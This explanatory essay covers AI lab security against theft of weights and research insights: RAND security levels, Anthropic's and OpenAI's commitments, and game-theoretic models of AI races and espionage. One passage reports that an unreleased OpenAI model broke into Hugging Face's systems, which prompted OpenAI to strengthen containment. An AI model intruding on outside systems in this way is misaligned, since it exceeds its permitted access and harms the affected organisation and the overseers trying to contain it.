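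One of Anthropic's remaining promises depends on its lead over competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a theft that shortened the lead could release Anthropic from it.

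OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security controls but names no attacker class or RAND level. The controls are encryption of weights, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access, staff screening, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Outside auditors and testers check OpenAI's security. Several of the controls resemble RAND's SL3 measures, but the list doesn't show whether they would stop an OC3 attacker, let alone an OC4 one. For example, a company may require two people to approve access to its weights and still have a forgotten copy on another server.

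AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical response to OpenAI's main safety policy as it stood in 2025, had already asked the company to say which threats it planned to withstand and which it didn't. It also asked for a plan to make SL5 possible and for independent audits or published test results. The governance framework mentions audits and tests but gives no results.

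Both companies have a reasonable excuse for some of this vagueness. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details to avoid informing attackers. But a company can name the class of attacker it expects to stop without explaining how. Anthropic also promises a full outside review of any risk report that covers a model able to automate AI research, if the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The reviewers would see nearly everything, including the security measures, and could publish their opinion without revealing those details.

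Both documents also concentrate on weights. The companies may guard their insights better than they disclose, but their public commitments seem closer to those of the developer with SL4 weights and SL2 insights than to those of one that protects both equally. Neither company has committed to SL4.

### What levels 4 and 5 cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect SL1 and SL2 to cause researchers little trouble. Researchers would notice SL3, but security-conscious companies in defence and other regulated industries already work under similar security. At SL4 and SL5, a developer would have to change how it does research.

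At SL4 for insights, nobody may bring personal devices into secure research areas, and sensitive work runs on computers with no internet connection. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved locations. They may not use coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. A frontier developer could run its own model locally instead, but its researchers couldn't use a competitor's assistant even if it were better.

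SL5 goes much further, ending remote work on algorithmic insights and possibly requiring some staff to live on site. Only people cleared by one country's government may see the most sensitive insights, so foreign researchers would lose routine access. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice over scientists with communist sympathies. The security rules still apply when a critical system fails, even if that means a long outage.

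The biggest drawback of SL5 may be compartmentalisation itself. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, such as a new way of choosing data and a new way of training. At SL5, the people working on one would know almost nothing about the other, so the company would have to rely on a few people with a wider view to spot the connection. It might also run the same failed experiment twice.

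The experts in both studies argued most about measures like these. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, supporters of strong security and those worried about the expense mostly agreed that it was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense. Opinion on physical defences, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, split by profession. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or good value, while most people from intelligence considered them essential against states. Intelligence officers have seen more state espionage, but they have also spent their careers in organisations that can work slowly.

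Neither panel quantified the loss of research speed. OpenAI provided a partial example in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The article also reported that tighter controls may now require substantial computing power and slower training. But OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models rather than prevent theft, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The measures against the two dangers overlap, since isolated networks and close monitoring hinder both. Even so, a pause during a safety overhaul is weak evidence of how much working at SL4 would permanently slow research.

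AI monitoring could reduce some of these burdens. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of theft and other problems. Researchers might then need fewer approvals, because the company could catch misuse soon after it happened. However, central logs conflict with the principle of keeping insights in separate compartments. They would also be an attractive target for theft, so Anthropic would have to guard them at least as well as its best secrets.

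A company can't reach SL5 through spending alone, and perhaps not SL4 either. A private firm can screen applicants, but it can't grant a government clearance or search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts. It also needs to know how foreign agencies operate, and much of that knowledge is secret. SL5 calls for buildings that meet the US government's standards for its most sensitive intelligence, which can take years to build and approve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any developer that might need these levels to start planning early.

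Government help could have drawbacks, because a state that vets a company's researchers and approves its buildings gains influence over the company and perhaps access to its secrets. RAND mostly assumed that the spies would be foreign, but warned that weights would be much harder to protect for developers in countries whose intelligence services run operations at home.

### What the ratings can establish

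Experts are well placed to find gaps in security. If a company stores a second copy of its weights on a poorly protected server, a specialist can see the problem without estimating how likely anyone is to exploit it. Excellent defences elsewhere don't compensate, because a thief needs only one way in. Some experts also know of cases that the public doesn't. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check such testimony, but a list based only on published cases would have missed real threats.

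Each feasibility score measures how likely the most capable attacker in a class is to succeed at one step that helps the thief, so it isn't the probability of a complete theft. RAND asked experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and most frontier developers presumably have better defences. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the researchers settled on a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average.

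The security levels have a similar limit, because the researchers based them on judgement and evidence from past attacks rather than on trial attacks against an SL4 system. Readers can't tell from these studies whether "likely" means that an SL4 system would stop 70% of OC4 operations or 99%.

The difference between stopping 95% and 99% of operations matters a great deal because attackers can try again. If 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) when the system stops 95% of operations, and about 18% when it stops 99%. The number of attempts matters just as much, and it depends on what governments and rivals want, which security specialists can't infer from a list of defences.

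The attacker classes may also be going out of date. They assume that a difficult operation takes many skilled people, but an attacker can now leave much of the work to AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that the difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers is no longer technical skill but how well they coordinate the work. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. One person with such a model might be able to do what took a team of ten when RAND drew up its classes.

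Defenders have the same tools, so the overall effect on theft is uncertain. A developer's security could still fall a level even if its defences stay the same, because weaker attackers have become more capable. Developers appear to be adjusting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that month, found that models' hacking ability led to more of the report's changes, including changes to the appendix on weight security, than any other factor.

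Researchers would need records of incidents to learn how often theft happens. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a policy framework that counts unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If developers had to report every such incident, fewer of the thefts they noticed would stay secret. Reports of leaked insights would be much less complete, because a company rarely finds out when an employee reveals one in conversation.

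## Models in which spying reveals how far a rival has got

A spy's report of a rival's test scores may change how much risk the two competitors take, even though it doesn't change what either can build. Game theorists have studied this effect since 2013, using models of races in which a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their best-known result is that competitors who know each other's capabilities run a greater risk of disaster than competitors who don't. This is true only in some races, so a spy's report doesn't always increase the danger.

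### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

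Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At *μ* = 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, and skipping every precaution would rarely change the winner. At *μ* = 0.5, a team's precautions can easily matter more than its capability.

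Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in each of three situations, which differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

**No information.** No team knows any capability, even its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *es*, because the team expects *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s* if an equally careful rival does. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut costs it *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so:

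*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if *μ* is at least *en*

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. A strong team can afford more caution because it will probably win anyway. The same balance of gain and loss gives:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/*K*, or 1 if *x* is at least *K*, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1

The most capable team always wins. The average risk over all the capabilities it might have is:

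1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *μ* is below *K*, and *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) otherwise

**Public information.** Everyone knows every capability, and only the gap *Δ* between the two best teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − *Δ*, so a win is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team will therefore try to overtake whenever *es* is greater than *Δ*, and the leader prevents this by choosing:

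*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ* is at least *e*

Two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions at all, which makes disaster certain. The average risk over all possible gaps is:

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*) if *μ* is at least *e*

For smaller *μ*, the last term drops out.

### Two races worked through

With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

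| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |

In the race with the higher enmity, *K* is 2, and the private risk is 1 − (2 × 2)/(3 × 2) = 1/3. The public risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. In the other race, *K* is 1.5, and the private risk is 1 − (2 × 1)/(3 × 1.5) = 5/9. The public risk is again 5/12 because it depends only on the ratio of *μ* to *e*, which is 2 in both races.

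So publishing every team's capability makes one race more dangerous and the other safer. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* gives only the first result, that the risk grows as teams learn more about each other. Later in the paper, Armstrong and colleagues add that public information can be safer than private information when *μ* and enmity are both low.

Individual pairs of teams show where the difference comes from. In the race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, a leader with a capability of 1.8 might face a rival with 1.5. With private information, the leader chooses a safety of 0.9, and the risk is 10%. With public information, it knows that its rival is only 0.3 behind and cuts its safety to 0.3, so the risk is 70%. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2 instead, the risk is 40% with private information. Public information removes that risk, because the leader can see that its rival could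 not win even by skipping all safety precautions.

In both races, public knowledge raises the risk if the gap is smaller than *e*/(1 + *e*) of the leader's capability, which is half at *e* = 1 and a third at *e* = 0.5. The weaker team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere below the leader's, so public knowledge raises the risk in half of all pairings in the race with more enmity and a third in the other.

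Harm in half of the pairings might seem to leave the average unchanged. It would, except that safety can't exceed 1. A very capable leader with private information is already careful, so learning that its rival is far behind makes little difference, while learning that its rival is close can still frighten it badly. This is why public knowledge compares worse as *μ* rises. At *e* = 0.5 it is the safer option until *μ* reaches 5/3, and at *e* = 1 it is never safer. For *μ* of at least 1 + *e*, public knowledge is more dangerous when:

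*μ* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*)

At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, both risks are small, but the risk with public information (9.7%) is about seven times the risk with private information (1.3%). Only weak teams take risks when information is private, so a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak. When information is public, two strong teams can also produce a dangerous winner if they happen to be close.

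The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 60% with no information and about 67% with either private or public information. Adding teams always increases the risk when information is absent or public. When information is private and *μ* is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

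Firms' enmity is easier to change than their talent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model with a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms promised half, and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would in effect fall to 0.5. A leader that knew it was 0.3 ahead would then double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Bova and colleagues find that firms would usually still want to make the promise after learning each other's capabilities.

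### How long a lead has to be

The model does not measure time, but its units of capability can be roughly converted into months. One point of capability equals the performance a team gives up by going from no precautions to full ones. At an enmity of 1, a leader that knows how far ahead it is therefore takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as long as the delay they would cause. At an enmity of 0.5, half that lead is enough.

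Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones on average. If enmity were 1 and full precautions would delay the leader by 14 months, a leader seven months ahead would take only half of them. If full precautions would delay it by seven months or less, it would take them all. Nobody has a good measurement of that delay, and converting months into capability assumes that capability grows steadily with time. Still, the example shows that whether a lead is long enough for full precautions depends on how much they would delay the leader.

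The situation with no information probably can't occur now. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to reality, because AI researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard the task was or which approach would work. Developers today can test their models and compare them with those that rivals have released. A spy can mostly add knowledge of unreleased models, so it is more useful to compare private information with public information.

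### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a chance that depends on the size of the advantage. Two states compete, and each one's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety. The probability that state 1 wins is:

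exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The parameter *m*, decisiveness, measures how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its performance. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 10. As *m* rises without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

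The effect of decisiveness, *m*, can be seen when two states are equally capable and know it. If one cuts its safety, *s*, by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *εm*/4. Each extra win is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity, but the cut lowers the state's payoff by *ε* in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/(*em*), with *s* capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, both states take full precautions if *m* is 2 or less, half precautions at *m* = 4 and a fifth at *m* = 10. Even a race between evenly matched, bitter rivals is therefore safe if luck matters enough, because cutting safety then does little to raise the chance of winning.

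States that know they are far apart take more precautions, but the improvement is mostly on the leader's side. A leader with a large advantage will almost certainly win, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. The laggard may stay reckless. For extremely decisive races, Emery-Xu and colleagues derive a formula in which the laggard's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that knows it is hopelessly behind takes only a tenth of full precautions. This does no harm in the basic model, because the laggard almost never wins and only the winner's safety counts.

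A related model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also suggests that a gap doesn't make every laggard cautious. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

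Whether the calming or the alarming effect of public knowledge is stronger depends on decisiveness, *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

As *m* falls and the race becomes less decisive, two states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because each cut in safety gains them less. With private information, the two states usually differ in performance by a fair amount, so a small fall in *m* hardly changes either state's chances, and their safety rises more slowly. In this model, knowing one's own capability never makes the race safer than knowing neither side's.

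At the settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, the extra danger of public knowledge doesn't keep growing with decisiveness. The 2013 formulas, which describe the limit of a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49% for both private and public information. Public knowledge therefore does its harm in races that are decisive but not perfectly so. At a higher *μ* it would do harm in the limit too, under the condition given above. (The article prints that condition with a cube where the first square should be. With a cube, public information would come out safer at *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, which contradicts the risks of 5/12 and 1/3.)

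Nobody can observe *m* directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it is low early in research, when luck and the choice of approach matter most, and high once everyone can see what remains to be done. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a chain reaction ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it sharply increased its spending.

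If the pattern holds for AI, a spy's report about a close rival would become more dangerous as the path to the goal became clearer. It may not hold, because a competitor with an unexpected idea could still overtake a developer whose path is fairly clear, such as one improving a known type of model by adding computing power. The race would then be less decisive than it looked.

### When the loser's precautions also matter

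The loser of an AI race may have run dangerous experiments of its own before the winner finished. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average:

*γ* × winner's safety + (1 − *γ*) × loser's safety

The weight *γ* lies between 0.5 and 1. At 1 the model is the basic one, and at 0.5 both sides' precautions count equally.

The risk rises as *γ* falls, whatever the states know about each other. This is partly because each state now bears only some of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. In the race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams with no information chose full safety, and the risk was zero. If the loser's precautions count equally, the teams' equilibrium safety falls to 0.5, and the risk rises to 50%.

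The loser is also likely to be the less capable side, which tends to cut corners, so the reckless laggard of the basic model becomes a real danger. This weakens the argument that knowledge is harmless whenever the gap is wide, because a spy's report can reassure the leader without making the laggard any more careful.

High decisiveness combined with a low *γ* is particularly bad. In simulations with public information, such races quickly approached the maximum risk even when enmity was still fairly low.

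### Do past races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases.

| What states knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Little about each other | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Each other's capabilities | Space race: high risk | States without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

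The space race fits these models best. Both superpowers knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower gave the American one low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried. Its first launch attempt failed in December, and it put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. Public knowledge of a close rival clearly sped up the American programme, although the danger was nothing like a shared catastrophe.

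The missile case is less convincing as an example of private information. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief by boasting about their production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up, but the United States built missiles faster. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, while the United States had 40.

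By then the United States had the larger force, and a wrong estimate, rather than the lack of one, had driven its build-up. The country kept building after it learned the truth, and by 1965 it had produced more than 1,000 missiles. In the model, a leader that discovers it is far ahead should relax, but the United States did not. Later Soviet production, domestic politics or a wish to stay ahead could explain this, but the model includes none of them.

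South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without provoking rivals to build their own. It is hard to identify a close competitor it was racing against. The treaty case has an obvious exception, North Korea, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity. The four cases were chosen to fit the theory's four categories, so they illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it.

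### Watching a rival slow down

Teams in both models choose their safety level once. They can't see a rival slow down and respond by slowing down themselves, so the models leave out one of the main benefits that knowledge could bring.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Every advance of the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may keep racing until disaster strikes.

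Better visibility can still backfire when a firm has only moderate trust in its rival, which might be of a type that never stops. With quick detection, the firm loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, stopping immediately may no longer be a possible outcome. It becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the most advanced AI model gets ahead of safety research. The firms can tacitly agree to keep pace with safety research, each ready to race if the other does.

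Hidden models weaken this arrangement. If a firm's internal work stays hidden for a time *L*, it can race unnoticed for that long and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, a cheating firm would be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh show that visibility matters most when the danger is moderate, because the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. They race when the danger is low, however much they can see, and can both keep to the safe pace when it is high enough, whatever the delay.

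A spy inside a rival could shorten *L*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists hacking and human sources among the ways to learn how capable a secret AI project is, and rates the feasibility of hacking as medium. But a spy nobody suspects won't deter cheating, because a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, working openly inside the company.

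These results limit the claim that knowledge raises risk. The same spy might report both that a rival is close, which can start a dangerous sprint, and what the rival is doing, which can help both sides avoid one if the news is timely.

### Spies who work for only one side

Neither the 2013 model nor its revision includes espionage. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the public-information case could describe a world where espionage has made secrets impossible to keep, and they name spying on rivals as a subject for future work. In both models, public information is free, accurate and available to everyone at once, and each competitor knows that the others have it. A real spy, by contrast, usually reports to only one side without the victim's knowledge.

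Suppose that in the 2013 model, again with two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, one team secretly learns the other's capability. The victim suspects nothing, so it chooses its safety as it would with private information. The spying team can then choose the highest safety that still lets it win.

| Who knows the rival's capability | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team | 1/3 |
| Only the more capable team | 1/6 |
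| Only the less capable team | 1/2 |
| Both teams | 5/12 |

A leader that spies can find out that its rival is weaker than it feared and stop sacrificing safety to stay ahead, which halves the risk. Spying by the laggard shows it exactly how far it must lower its own safety to overtake. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.8 and the laggard's is 1.5. The unsuspecting leader chooses a safety of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.9. The laggard can beat that score with a safety just under 0.6, which raises the risk from 10% to 40%.

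If the spying team is equally likely to be ahead or behind, the average risk is still 1/3, the same as if nobody had spied, because two large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In this example, secret spying by the team that is behind is even more dangerous than public knowledge, because the leader doesn't know it needs to defend its position. The knowledge described in the prosecutors' allegations about the recordings at OpenAI would be one-sided in this way if anyone passed it to a competitor.

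The calculation assumes that the victim doesn't suspect spying. A leader that did might cut its safety in advance, even if no spy existed. A commenter on the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* raises the opposite problem, that without spies a leader can't know it is leading and may assume the worst. The 2013 model partly avoids this problem by assuming that every team knows the range its rivals' capabilities could fall in. A real developer facing a secret state project may not know that range.

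False intelligence can do more damage than either ignorance or the truth. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead, but it believes a report that its lead is only 0.1. If it follows the rule for public information, it cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 90%. The error could come from a careless analyst, an exaggerating source or a rival that wants to look stronger than it is.

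Something like this may have happened in the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so the mistaken estimates can't fully explain its lack of caution. *Safety Features* also reports that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress in AI.

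Both models also treat capability as fixed, so neither allows for a spy who steals a rival's training method along with its test scores, which would change the gap between the teams. The teams in either model do not decide whether spying is worthwhile or how much to spend on keeping spies out.

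## Models in which spying is a choice the players make

Spying costs money, and a target that expects it can change its plans, hide them or plant false ones. Economists have modelled these responses since at least the 1980s, mostly for ordinary companies. In these models, the players decide whether to spy, and sometimes how well, by weighing the cost against what they expect to learn.

### Buying a look at a rival's decision

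Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, analyse two-player games in which the players decide on their actions before play begins, but one can buy a noisy signal about the other's decision. A more accurate signal costs more, and the target knows how accurate the spy's signal is.

Wang (2024) explains in *Strategically Acting on Information* that spying has two opposing effects in such a game. The direct effect is that the spy can fit its own action to the target's. The indirect effect is that the target, knowing the spy is watching, can commit to an action, confident that the spy will see it and respond, and so gain the advantage of moving first.

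A game from Barrachina Monfort's *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage* (2012), with numbers added here, shows both effects. An incumbent monopolist decides whether to expand its capacity, and an entrant decides whether to enter the market. Each cell gives the incumbent's payoff first.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent expands** | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't expand** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

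Without spying, both firms act unpredictably in the Nash equilibrium. The incumbent expands half the time and the entrant enters two thirds of the time. Their average payoffs are 1.33 for the incumbent and 0 for the entrant.

If the entrant has a perfect spy and the incumbent suspects nothing, the entrant enters only when the incumbent hasn't expanded. The direct effect of the spying is to raise the entrant's average payoff to 0.5 and lower the incumbent's to 1.

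If the incumbent knows about the spy, it knows that expanding will keep the entrant out and earn the incumbent a payoff of 2, while not expanding will lead the entrant to enter and leave the incumbent with 0. It therefore always expands. The entrant's payoff falls back to zero, so the indirect effect cancels everything the entrant gained from spying, and the incumbent does better than it did when there was no spy.

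Spying matters in this game because the incumbent's choice is uncertain. In an equilibrium where both players play fixed actions, a spy has nothing to find out, and all equilibria of this kind remain equilibria in Solan and Yariv's model, according to Barrachina Monfort's review of the field. Cheap spying can change the equilibria in which players randomise, and can create new equilibria, some of which are better for both players.

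### How a company can gain from being spied on

Real spies make mistakes. Barrachina Monfort, who later published this part of his thesis with his supervisors Yair Tauman and Amparo Urbano as *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (2014), lets the accuracy of the entrant's reports vary from 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100%. At first he assumes that both firms know the figure. For the payoffs above, his formulas give these results:

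| Accuracy | Incumbent expands | Entrant enters | Incumbent's average payoff | Entrant's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of the time | 67% of the time | 1.33 | 0 |
| 55% | 45% | 60% | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| Just under 60% | 40% | 52% | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 21% | 1.87 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | Never | 2.00 | 0 |

Up to 60%, both firms gain from better spying. The incumbent has a fair chance of getting away with not expanding, so it often takes that chance, and the entrant profits by catching it. Above 60%, the incumbent takes all the gains:

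1. The incumbent expects the entrant to notice if it doesn't expand, so it usually expands.
2. The entrant knows this and distrusts any report that the incumbent hasn't expanded. At 80% accuracy, such a report is as likely to be wrong as right.
3. The entrant stays out whenever its spies report an expansion, and a third of the time when they report none.
4. The incumbent keeps its monopoly more often, and its average payoff rises.

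Barrachina Monfort concludes that the incumbent should be willing to subsidise its rival's spying.

The result depends on the incumbent knowing how good the spying is. When only the entrant knows, better spying never hurts the entrant, and helps it once the spying is good enough. In that case, an incumbent that expects good spying is best off if the entrant's spies are actually useless.

The entrant may also be able to choose how accurate its spies are. If the incumbent can see this choice, the entrant in this example should stop at 60%, even if perfect spies cost only slightly more. If the incumbent can't see it and accuracy is free, the entrant will always be tempted to choose more. The incumbent expects this, so the only equilibrium has perfect spying, constant expansion and no profit for the entrant. Secrecy hurts the entrant here because it can't convince the incumbent that it chose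 less accurate spies.

### Stealing the research itself

A spy can also steal a technique, and the target may then do less research because it expects to share the rewards. Some models leave out this effect on research by starting from a technology that already exists. In one of them, a 1999 model by Gaisford and Whitney that Barrachina Monfort reviews, France steals aircraft technology from the United States to lower Airbus's costs. France gains and the United States loses if only France spies, but both may gain from the exchange of technology if both spy. These results depend heavily on how the companies compete, and if they compete on price, spying hurts France too.

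In *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022) let the target decide how much research to do. A product needs a breakthrough, which no patent can protect, and then a period of development. Only firm A can make the breakthrough, but either firm can develop the product once it knows the secret, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. At the start, firm B can spend money to raise its chance *μ* of infiltrating firm A. If firm B succeeds, it immediately sees everything firm A learns.

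Firm A doesn't know whether a breakthrough is possible, and it grows more pessimistic the longer it searches without success. It gives up when its belief that a breakthrough is possible falls to:

*k*/(*ηV*), where *V* = *μV*₂ + (1 − *μ*)*V*₁

Here *k* is the running cost of research, and *η* is the rate at which breakthroughs arrive if they are possible. *V*₁ is the breakthrough's value to firm A if it develops the product alone, and *V*₂ is the value if firm B is developing it too. A higher chance of infiltration lowers *V*, so firm A gives up sooner.

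The effect can be large. In one of the model's numerical examples, there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is possible, and both firms are equally good at development. If the prize is 2, firm A makes the breakthrough 27% of the time when it is sure there is no spy, 19% when it thinks there is a 50% chance of a spy, and 5% when it is sure there is one. Spying too much therefore hurts firm B's own prospects, because firm A may stop before there is anything to steal.

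A bigger prize makes both research and theft more attractive. Chen and colleagues show that the extra spying can outweigh the extra reward, so stronger patents on the final product can lead to less research.

Firm A's research also depends on how the spying happens. Firm A does more research when the threat comes from an independent hacker than when it comes from firm B, because it can bid against firm B for the hacker's silence, assuming the hacker keeps the bargain. If firm B can break in only once, it picks a random moment between the early stage, when there is probably nothing to take, and the late stage, when firm A may have finished. Firm A slows its research during the period when the break-in could happen. In the version that Chen and colleagues solve, firm A eventually does as much research as it would have done without the threat, but later.

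Kao and Tadepalli's finding that victims of economic espionage cut their research spending fits this model only loosely. Those cuts followed actual thefts, whereas firm A cuts back because it fears one. The effect on a frontier developer is probably also weaker than in the model, because the developer can earn money from a new technique for months before a rival catches up and may lose its customers if it stops improving its AI models.

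### Bluffs, planted stories and spies who play dumb

A target that can't keep spies out may try to mislead them. In another of Barrachina Monfort's models, an incumbent runs a research project to cut its costs, and a potential entrant doesn't know whether the project worked. If it failed, the incumbent can still charge the low price that a successful firm would charge, hoping to deter the entrant. Moderately accurate spying makes this bluff less effective, because the entrant enters whenever its spies report a failure. If the incumbent knows the spying is very accurate, it stops bluffing and sets its price according to its real costs.

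Planted stories can also backfire. Ho, who models military spying, recounts a theory that Saddam Hussein sent out fake defectors with lurid claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, expecting inspectors to find nothing and the American government to look foolish. If the theory is right, he misjudged how his enemies would respond.

The target may also bribe the spy. Barrachina Monfort describes a 2008 model by Ho in which a private investigator can take money from the person under investigation and give the client false information. The client can reduce this risk at a reasonable cost by hiring two investigators and paying each based on how well they perform relative to the other.

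Using a secret can reveal that a spy has it, so in Wang's model a spy who can always predict the target's move sometimes guesses wrong on purpose. The target keeps a running estimate of how often the spy guesses right, and ends the relationship for good once the estimate passes a limit. If the limit is 25%, a spy who has reached it must fail three times before it can safely succeed again. Hiding this ability indefinitely is worthwhile only if the spy values a success in the next round at more than about 82% of one now. If the limit is 10%, that figure rises to about 93%, so a more suspicious target pushes an impatient spy to take what it can and leave.

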